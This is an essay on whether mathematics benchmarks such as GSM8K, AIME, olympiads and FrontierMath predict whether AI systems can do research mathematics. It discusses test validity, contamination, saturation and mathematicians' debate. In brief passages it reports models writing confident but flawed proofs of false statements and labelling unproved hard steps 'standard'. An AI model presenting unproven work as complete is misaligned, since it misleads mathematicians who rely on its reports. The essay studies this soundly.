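# Do mathematics benchmarks predict whether AI can do research mathematics?

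## The tests, and what it means for a score to predict

Researchers measure the mathematical ability of AI systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and produce text in reply. Skuse explains in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that mathematics is appealing as a test because it requires exact, step-by-step reasoning and a computer can often check the result. The early benchmarks contained school arithmetic, while some of the latest contain open problems, which nobody had solved when the AI attempted them. Many people assume that a system that scores well on benchmarks will soon do well in research.

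Results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 show why that assumption needs checking. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave it the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest high-school students, and its proofs earned 98% of the marks. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, gave the same model one attempt at each of 68 open problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-5.5 solved none of them, and the best of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

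These results don't contradict each other, but the tests differ in too many ways for either result to explain the other. The olympiad problems had known solutions that a talented teenager could find in hours, while most of the Erdős problems had occupied specialists for decades. The model also had to write its Erdős proofs, but not its olympiad proofs, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A zero on the Erdős problems could come from weak mathematics, weak Lean skills or too small a budget.

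Open problems also differ from one another. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those 68 for their difficulty and interest. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also scored zero on the Erdős set, proposed a proof or a counterexample for 82 of them, and stronger models raised the total to 125. No expert checked these answers, and some exploited loose wording. One "refuted" a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture was probably never meant to cover. Still, the same model had very different results on the two sets of open problems.

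### The ladder of tests

The main tests range in difficulty from school mathematics to problems that mathematicians haven't solved. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is to find the total capacity of three classes when one holds 120 students and the other two each hold an eighth as many (the answer is 150). Near the top of the range, one of the Erdős problems is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. After decades of work, mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but not which.

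| Test | What the solver faces | Scoring | Does a solution already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems of two to eight steps | A program compares the final number with a stored answer | Yes, in public |
| MATH | 12,500 problems from high-school competitions | A program compares the final answer | Yes, in public |
| AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) | A yearly contest without calculators | A program compares the final answer | Yes, in public after the contest |
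| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours | Graders mark written proofs | Yes, in public after the contest |
| FrontierMath | 338 problems, from undergraduate to research level | A program checks a number or other mathematical object | Yes, mostly kept private |
| First Proof | Ten statements per round from mathematicians' own research | In the second round, expert referees graded written proofs | Yes, but unpublished at the time of the test |
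| HorizonMath | 113 problems, most of them open, with a formula or construction as the answer | A program checks the answer's properties or its numerical value | For most, no |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open problems | A program checks a Lean proof | No, when the test began |

The tests get harder down the table, but they also change in other ways at different rows. The olympiad requires a proof instead of a short answer. FrontierMath goes back to short answers, on much harder material. The last two rows are the only ones without a guarantee that somebody has already solved the problem.

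### Three ways to check an answer

In a final-answer problem, the grader scores only the number or expression at the end. On FrontierMath, the model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, and a script compares the result with the known solution. Epoch AI wants a model to have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics, so the answers are large numbers or complicated objects. Repeating the check for each new model takes almost no effort. But the reasoning doesn't count, and Dekoninck and colleagues note the criticism that models can learn to produce correct answers without really solving the problems.

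Some open problems allow a similar check even though no stored answer exists. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of such problems, whose answers are hard to find but easy to test. If the task is to construct a grid of numbers with certain properties, a computer can test for those properties. If the task is to find an exact formula for a constant, the computer compares the formula's value with the constant's to up to 20 digits, and a match is strong evidence but not a proof. Most open problems can't be checked this way because they call for a proof of a general statement.

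Written proofs have to be read and graded, either by experts or by AI. For the second round of First Proof, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 specialists and sent each solution to two or three of them under a random animal name, so that the referees didn't know which system had written it. The referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and it passed if it needed at most minor revisions. They often found that a solution gave routine steps in meticulous detail but called the hardest step "standard" without proving it. It takes an expert to catch this, and experts have to grade new solutions for every new system. AI judges are cheaper but less reliable. In the olympiad trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging alone, gave 66% of the marks to proofs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After human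 review, the score was 47%.

A Lean proof states the problem and the whole argument in code, and Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, adds a separate checker, which confirms that the model has proved exactly the statement it received, allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and runs the entire proof through the kernel again from scratch. Readers still have to trust the kernel, the checker and the sealed environment in which the checker runs. They also have to trust Bloom, who compared the machine-made translations with the original problems himself, because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the original.

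### Validity

Psychologists had to work out what a test score means long before AI researchers did. They cannot observe intelligence or depression directly, so their tests sample behaviour that reflects it. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores support claims about the hidden quality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that their test measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

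Two narrower kinds of validity matter most for mathematics. The first, content validity, is how well the tasks in a test represent the work it is meant to stand for. Bean and colleagues give the AIME as an example of a gap between the two. Contestants have no calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore predicts little about how a language model will handle larger numbers, which such models struggle with. A reader can find a gap like this by comparing the questions with a description of the work, before any system has taken the test.

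Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast a criterion, which is later performance on the real work. Establishing it requires data. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, give the example of a benchmark of exam-style medical questions, for which a good criterion would be a model's accuracy in diagnosing actual patients. They also warn against assuming that an exam valid for humans is also valid for language models. Those exams have been shaped by decades of observing human candidates, and there is no compelling reason to expect the same link between score and competence in a language model. The warning also applies to mathematics. Skuse points out that Olympiad medallists are far more likely than other people to make important discoveries later, but this evidence comes from people who were also curious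 enough to spend their careers on mathematics.

Measuring predictive validity requires several systems that differ in both their test scores and their later results in research. If all of them score 97%, or if none of them solves any research problems, there is no correlation to compute. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence but easier to get. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes that MATH, AIME and FrontierMath scores should converge if the tests measure the same ability. But all three are tests of final answers, and their scores could converge without predicting success in research.

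Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". The same problem arises with harder benchmarks whenever someone infers that a model can do research because it solves hard problems.

### Four criteria that go by one name

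"Research mathematics" is too loose to serve as a criterion, because it covers at least four achievements that can come apart.

One research task is proving a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a larger theorem, after someone else has chosen the statement. In the first round of First Proof, the contributors already had proofs of roughly five pages or less, so each task was known to be possible and fairly short.

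Open problems lack those assurances. The statement may be false, the proof may run to hundreds of pages, and existing methods may not be enough. The problem may also turn out to be easy. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and could be solved with simple changes to well-known techniques, while a few were famous and had been studied in many papers.

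Formalisation is the translation of a statement or proof from mathematical prose into a language such as Lean. It can take far more work than the original proof, because Lean's library lacks many results that a paper would cite. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, and a later effort to formalise it ran to 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI. A system may be able to find such a proof but not formalise it, or to formalise known proofs but not find new ones.

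The last achievement is running a research programme, which means choosing the questions, inventing definitions and building theories in which the questions can be answered. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) say that most of the important parts of modern research are work of this kind. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on a dynamics that Richard Hamilton invented. They state that First Proof tests only the final stage, when the question and the framework are already in place.

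Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, also includes the work that follows a proof in the programme. Other mathematicians must verify the result, understand it, use it in their own work and eventually teach it. In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique, trained students and produced a textbook chapter along the way, so the number of solved problems could also indicate progress on these other goals. Tao expects it to become a weaker indicator if people use AI only to increase that number.

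A test can predict lemma-proving without predicting research. Suppose a group of number theorists builds a test from 100 lemmas in its unpublished papers. System A proves 80 and system B proves 60. Over the next year the group gives both systems every new lemma that comes up, and A proves 79% and B 61%, so the test predicted each system's success rate to within one percentage point. The group then gives each system a subject, a year and a budget, but no list of lemmas. A proves 500 true statements that nobody in the field has a use for. B proves 50, including some facts about a new definition that lets the group return to a problem it had abandoned.

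The ranking has flipped because B was better at choosing lemmas, and the test didn't measure that skill. A mathematician had already chosen each lemma, knowing that a larger argument needed it. Even if people keep choosing the lemmas, success at proving whole theorems isn't proportional to the test scores. Suppose a theorem needs ten lemmas and success on each is independent of the others. A then proves all ten about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power) and B about 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power), so a gap of 20 points on the test becomes a factor of nearly 18.

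### Contamination, saturation, harness and autonomy

Contamination is the presence of a problem or its solution in a model's training data. It has probably raised scores on GSM8K, since models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. It is often hard to tell where a given proof falls. Using open problems prevents models from reproducing published solutions, but only while the problems stay open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, from AI systems and others. When a model's training data is recent enough to include some of these solutions, Epoch AI can drop those problems and compare all models on the rest.

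A test is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. Scores on MATH rose from about 5% at its release in 2021 to more than 90% by 2024. A yearly set of AIME problems has 30 questions, so a system at 97% misses about one, and a better system could get only about one more right. Readers can also easily take saturation as evidence of broader ability than the test measures. A mathematician writing in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cautions that even a full score on its separate set of open problems would not make AI superhuman in every aspect of research, because that set contains only a certain type of question.

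A harness is software that splits a problem into steps, calls a model many times and checks its work. Academic teams in the second round of First Proof showed that a harness can produce better mathematics than the model alone, though this took a lot of computing. A score therefore depends on the harness and the amount of computing as well as the model, so two scores for the same model may come from quite different set-ups.

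Work is autonomous if no human contributes mathematics after the problem is stated. In the first round of First Proof, participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much help they gave them. In the second, the organisers ran the code themselves, without further interaction, and called autonomy "near-guaranteed". Tao says the claim that AI can do research mathematics leaves several details unspecified, including the level of supervision, the expense, the tasks, the fields, the success rate and the quality of the result. He writes that much of the public evidence omits these details because people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.

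## What mathematicians do, compared with what the tests ask

Judging the content validity of a mathematics test requires a description of mathematicians' work. William Thurston, whose ideas lie behind the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, gave one of the best-known descriptions in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He wrote that mathematicians had no quota of theorems to fill, and that they succeeded when they helped people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He thought this purpose was mistaken in a common picture of the subject, in which mathematicians start from axioms and definitions, take up important questions about them and look for proofs. He also objected that this picture doesn't explain where the questions come from.

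*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget Thurston was defending his own research, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but complained that it steered the discussion away from the reliability of published proofs. They were arguing about which parts of mathematical work matter most. Thurston's description of those parts is useful whichever side is right, and other mathematicians have since added to it.

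### The tasks in a research project

A project starts with a choice of question, and other people influence that choice. As a young man Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought that plenty of interesting questions remained within reach, and that people left because his papers were hard to learn from and because they wanted understanding and credit of their own. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) uses his story to illustrate the wider claim that mathematicians choose problems on the assumption that an audience will be able to follow them.

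The next step is a conjecture, a statement that somebody believes but hasn't proved. Thurston spent years building an intuition for three-dimensional spaces before he conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure. Two or three years later he proved this for a large class of them. Other topologists needed a while to understand what the conjecture meant and why it was relevant to them.

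Mathematicians also have to find out what others already know, and reading isn't always enough. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston discovered that experts accepted many facts that might have no written source, so he had to ask people. Terence Tao described a related difficulty when Epoch AI interviewed him and three other mathematicians in 2024. He said that in many research areas only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas.

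Most attempts at a hard problem fail, but they can still be worth making. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes, where the theorem states that two positive cubes never add up to a third. As he reconstructs it, he wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) and looked for a reason why none was itself a cube. Then he took the differences of the differences (12, 18, 24), which increase by 6 each time. He found that if you start with any fixed power and keep taking differences, you eventually get the same number over and over. This brought him no closer to a proof, but when his teachers reached the topic years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

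Tao told Epoch AI that the models of 2024 were bad at learning from failed approaches. He attributed this partly to their training data, since mathematicians publish only their best proofs. Those models are long out of date, but benchmarks have a similar gap, because they usually score only the answer a system submits and give no credit for a failed attempt that turned up something useful.

Once someone has a proof, other people have to check it and learn from it. Thurston thought mathematicians were not very good at checking every formal step but quite good at sensing where an argument was weak. Specialists came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain a proof to another in minutes, but the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk or 15 to 20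 pages to write up in a paper. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his own proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. The reverse was true of other parts.

Definitions can be harder to find than proofs. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives the example of Theorem 0.5 from one of his old preprints. He knew the theorem was true as soon as he thought of it, and proving it took only a few pages once the preliminaries were in place. The preliminaries, which extended about a dozen classical papers to a slightly more general set of axioms, were long but even easier. The hard part for him was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist, and then finding a framework in which he could state it easily. He later used one of his new definitions to solve a classical problem in his field. The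 solution permanently raised his standing, but he considers the definitions better mathematics than the solution.

If AI speeds up only some of these tasks, the whole project speeds up by less than those tasks do. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The remaining time goes on the steps that AI still does badly. Being 50% more productive means finishing a project in two-thirds of the old time, so if AI cut the time for its tasks to almost nothing, those tasks originally took only about a third of the total. This is one person's impression, and the proportions surely vary between fields and people.

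### Disagreement about the aim

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. But they called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. They worried, as Tao does in his own essay, that solving a problem may no longer bring the understanding it once did. They also feared that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could stifle new ideas.

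The argument is older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mainly because the calculation didn't help people understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about whether it was true had little to do with the controversy.

Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. He sees a spectrum among mathematicians. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, while others want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

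*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two further objections. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that mathematicians built institutions that reward output. Departments count papers, and hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. Thurston had made much the same complaint about credit for theorems. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that building on a formally verified machine proof extends that habit.

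This disagreement affects whether the tests are valid. Someone who mainly wants reliable answers to stated questions can regard a test of proofs as a fair sample of the work. But others mainly want understanding, which the test doesn't measure, because a system can score full marks with a proof from which nobody learns anything.

### Three problems compared

In the 2025 Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl contrasts the nine hours of the International Mathematical Olympiad with research problems that can take nine years. She also cites Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there.

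Buzzard's experience shows that a person can excel at olympiad problems and still be years away from doing research. It's weaker evidence about AI, because a new undergraduate has read very little of the literature, whereas a language model has trained on a great deal of it. The two may therefore fall short for different reasons.

FrontierMath is meant to be much closer to research. Epoch AI described the problems in Tier 4, its hardest tier, as "short-term research projects" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, wrote one of them. He told Research in Poland (2025) that it was essentially his own research hidden in the test, and that its solution took 13 dense pages. His instructions were to invent a completely new problem whose answer was a very large number.

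In a paper about sets of integers and their sums, the number theorist Mel Nathanson constructed sets with certain properties, but their size grew exponentially, and he asked whether anyone could do better. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that Gowers gave the question to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which took 17 minutes to produce a construction with quadratic growth, the best possible. The model replaced one component of Nathanson's proof with a more efficient one that specialists in combinatorics know well, though its use here wasn't obvious.

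| | Olympiad problem | Naskręcki's FrontierMath problem | Nathanson's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Four and a half hours for three problems | For an AI model, up to three hours and a million tokens (short pieces of text) | No limit |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes | Yes, 13 pages long | Nobody knew |
| Background needed | School mathematics and practice with similar problems | Expert knowledge of the author's field | Nathanson's paper and a standard idea from combinatorics |
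| Form of the answer | A written proof | One very large number | A construction and a proof that it works |
| Who chose the question? | The competition's organisers | Naskręcki, to suit the test | Nathanson, in his own research |

FrontierMath requires far more background knowledge than the olympiad, but the form of its answers makes it less like research. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports, from experience choosing problems for school competitions, that creative problems with numerical answers are surprisingly hard to write. When the answer is a number, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is in the calculation. FrontierMath's writers tried to avoid this, but most of the problems are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they succeeded.

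The difficulty of the problems is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a specialist would need several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest. Naskręcki thought that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach to a Tier 4 problem. These estimates may assume different amounts of prior knowledge. Epoch's page also records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so even expert authors with worked solutions had often made mistakes.

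Nathanson's question most resembles research because it came from actual research, but the model did only part of the work. Nathanson found the question and proved a first result, and Gowers chose it as worth trying and checked the model's answer. In a harder follow-up, the model started from a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, and replaced his exponential bound with a polynomial one. Rajagopal called the key idea "quite ingenious" and judged the result almost certainly correct. Gowers compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis but noted that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

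### One problem worked through

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* uses as an example a problem from KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for school students. A grasshopper jumps around on the positive integers and visits each exactly once. Can the lengths of its jumps also include every positive integer exactly once?

The solver has to guess the answer before proving it. The obvious route, 1, 2, 3 and so on, fails because it repeats a jump of length 1, and no length may occur twice. The grasshopper therefore has to make longer and longer jumps, which seem to leave more and more gaps behind, and this suggests the answer is no. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, consistently gave the wrong answer. Google's Gemini answered that the task was impossible, but its argument relied on the unproven assumption that the share of numbers visited must approach 100% along the way.

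The answer is in fact yes, because the grasshopper can fill the gaps as slowly as it likes. It alternates between two moves:

- To use the smallest missing length, it leaps far to the right, onto new ground, by more than that length and more than any earlier jump. Then it jumps the missing length further right.
- To visit the smallest missing number, it leaps so far to the right that both this jump and the jump back to the missing number are longer than any before.

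Starting from 1, the grasshopper can land on 3, 4, 7, 2, 8, 12, 19 and 5, with jumps of 2, 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 7 and 14. It eventually visits every number and uses every length, because each is either used along the way or becomes the smallest one missing. It never repeats a number or a length, because it always lands on a missing number or one larger than any it has visited, and every jump has the missing length or is longer than all the earlier ones. The two long jumps in the second move differ in length because one starts from the grasshopper's current position and the other ends at a number it hasn't visited.

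To solve this, a student has to make a guess, give up a tempting wrong idea, find a construction, check it and write it down. Research involves all of these steps on a larger scale. If the competition scored only the final yes or no, a student who guessed at random would be right half the time, and most of that work would receive no credit.

The student doesn't have to search the literature or invent a definition, and someone else has already found a question with a neat answer. A researcher would have to decide what to ask next. They could ask how far out the grasshopper must go before it has visited the first thousand numbers, but it isn't clear that the answer would interest anyone.

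### Whether a test has to resemble the work

Test scores could still predict research ability despite these differences. A doctor can estimate someone's risk of a heart attack from a blood sample, although the test looks nothing like a heart attack. Similarly, a mathematics test could leave out most of a researcher's tasks and still rank systems correctly if the abilities behind a high score also help with the tasks it leaves out.

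There are reasons to think benchmarks might predict research ability. Tao told Epoch AI that with tools to scan a million possible statements, mathematicians could see which were true and draw empirical conclusions. A strong prover would also help people choose conjectures, because they could discard the false ones with little effort. Richard Borcherds, also interviewed, gave little weight to claims that AI will never do certain things because it doesn't really understand. Strong chess players had told him the same about computers 20 or 30 years earlier, and the computers kept improving.

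Proving stated results is also a large part of research. Nathanson asked a precise question in a published paper, and a precise answer was useful to him whether or not the system that found it could have thought of the question. Doctoral students do a lot of this work. A benchmark that predicts only which systems will do it well is still useful.

But "proving" covers different kinds of problem. In early August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples. He added that models could also find difficult proofs and that he expected his description to go out of date quickly. A test with many problems that call for a counterexample might therefore have favoured those models over models better at long proofs.

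Test designers also favour tasks they can score. First Proof tests only the proving stage. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* explains that Epoch AI would ideally have drawn its separate collection of open problems at random from all unsolved problems. Epoch AI needed answers that a computer could check, so it ended up with relatively concrete problems that may not require building a theory.

It would be hard to fix this by adding a score for theory-building, because it can take years to see how useful good definitions are. Bessis posted his preprint in 2006 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians later filled in much of the missing groundwork in a 700-page book, and research papers were still citing the preprint in the 2020s. A referee in 2006 could have checked the few pages that prove Theorem 0.5, but would have had to guess how useful the definitions would become.

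## Competition problems and tests that check only the final answer

Final-answer tests cost little to run but go out of date quickly. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model on thousands of school word problems and compared it with children aged nine to 12. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the children scored 60% and the model 55%, a result that elated the researchers. By 2023 the same test was easy for OpenAI's best model.

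Competitions for older students stayed hard for models only a little longer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and HMMT, another high-school contest, and concludes that both contests are saturated. In August 2025 the same researchers built Apex, a set of 12 problems from that year's contests that none of the leading models they tried could solve. By the following spring the best score on it was 80%. Luck in the selection may explain some of that rise, since a model that fails a problem once can solve it on another try, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

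### Answers and proofs in competitions

OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, did far better on a test of final answers than on one that required proofs. OpenAI reported that the model scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME when it could use a Python interpreter for calculations, and *RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure. In July 2025 the MathArena project gave o4-mini and four other public models the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require written proofs. Emily Riehl reported in Scientific American that none of the five produced a single completely correct solution. The olympiad problems are also harder than the AIME's, so the need for a proof explains only part of the gap.

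Results from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad were similar. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that when Petrov and colleagues graded models' proofs, the best model released before the contest earned just under 5% of the marks. People often cited such results as evidence that language models could produce answers but couldn't reason. That evidence is now out of date, since GPT-5.4 earned 95% on the 2026 contest and GPT-5.5 earned 98%. The official jury of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, gave 86% to an open-weight DeepSeek model running in a harness, a score that would have placed it among the top three human participants.

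AIME scores were close to the maximum both before and after the models learned to write olympiad proofs, so they did not show this change.

Companies had meanwhile been testing stronger systems that the public couldn't use. In 2024 two Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. According to Garre and colleagues, the olympiad's coordinators certified Google's score of 35 points.

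The coordinators could vouch for the proofs but not for how the systems had found them. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether humans were involved and whether the results could be reproduced. Riehl pointed out that such systems often write several solutions and select the one they judge best, which she compared to several students working separately and handing in only the best paper. In a thread that Simon Willison copied to his weblog, Alexander Wei of OpenAI called his company's system an experimental research model and said OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The gold-level results were therefore good evidence of what a company could do with unknown resources, but poor evidence of what a mathematician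 could expect from the models on sale.

By 2026 the same public models had scores on both kinds of test, so the results can be compared directly. The scores below come from *Beyond Benchmarks*.

| Model | Final-answer competitions | Proofs, 2026 USA olympiad | Research questions with short answers | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 98% | 74% | 72% |
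| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 74% | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 95% | 67% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 47% | 58% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76% | 61% | 60% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73% | 51% | 56% | 14% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66% | 45% | 45% | 9% |

Models with better answer scores mostly wrote better proofs. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.86, where 1 would mean that both tests put the seven models in the same order. But the gaps between models differed on the two tests. Gemini was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on answers but 21 points behind it on proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth on answers but sixth on proofs. The proof scores come from only six problems, and the researchers warn against using such small sets to rank individual models.

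The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a test in which researchers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper, make it false, for instance by reversing an implication, and ask the model to prove it. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it has no proof, but most models failed most of the time.

A final-answer test can't reveal this weakness, because every question on it has an answer. In research, a mathematician who asks for a proof often doesn't know whether the statement is true. Suppose she gives 100 conjectures, half of them false, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the rate in the table, it would produce flawed proofs of about 42 of the 50 false ones, and she would have to find the mistake in each. GPT-5.5 would produce flawed proofs of about 14.

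### How FrontierMath was built and how its scores rose

FrontierMath was meant to remain a useful test for longer than the competitions. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its first problems, including professors and olympiad problem writers. Epoch AI required each problem to be new and unpublished, and had other mathematicians review it for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Number theory and combinatorics make up about a third of the subject labels in an early version, because they offer many hard questions with exact answers.

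The problems come in four tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of advanced undergraduate material or a hard competition, Tier 2 needs graduate training, and Tier 3 is like a small exploratory project for an advanced doctoral student. Tier 4, which Epoch AI completed in June 2025, originally contained 50 research-level problems, written mainly by professors and postdoctoral researchers.

When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, none of the six leading models it had tested had solved more than 2% of the problems. Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest problems, thought that in the near term people without an expert in the field could solve them only by combining a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and algebra software. A month after the announcement, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25% of a version with 180 problems.

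Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected a model with that FrontierMath score to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The released version of o3 was one of the five public models that failed to produce a complete solution there in July 2025. It may have been weaker than the version OpenAI had tested, but Glazer, who knew the FrontierMath problems, had still greatly overestimated what the score implied about proofs.

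The same model could also score very differently depending on who tested it. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath on its first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. This threefold difference is larger than most of the gaps between rival models that people cite as progress.

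AI systems went from solving few of the Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in less than a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15, or 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In May Google reported 48% for its AI co-mathematician, a system of several AI agents that work together on a problem. Epoch AI then corrected the problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new set in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the model of the same name.

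OpenAI's announcement gives the percentage but not the number of problems Astra solved. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones. Solving 40 of 41 gives 97.6%, whereas solving 42 of 43 would give 97.7%, so Astra probably missed one private problem. The same table's scores for Claude Fable 5 (90.2%, or 37 problems), Fable 5.1 (87.8%, or 36) and Opus 5 (73.2%, or 30) also match whole numbers of problems out of 41.

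On a set this small, one problem is worth about 2.4 points. Fable 5 solved one more problem than its successor, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. Astra solved three more than Fable 5. OpenAI states that it took each model's best score across different levels of reasoning effort, which tends to raise scores.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the tier, which is a fair description, since only one problem remains unsolved. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had expected this. In a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, he wrote that the designers of new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four properties: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who still outperform the AI. FrontierMath started with all four.

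### Errors in the problems

An error in a benchmark's answer key usually lowers the best systems' scores most, because they are the most likely to solve the problem correctly and be marked wrong.

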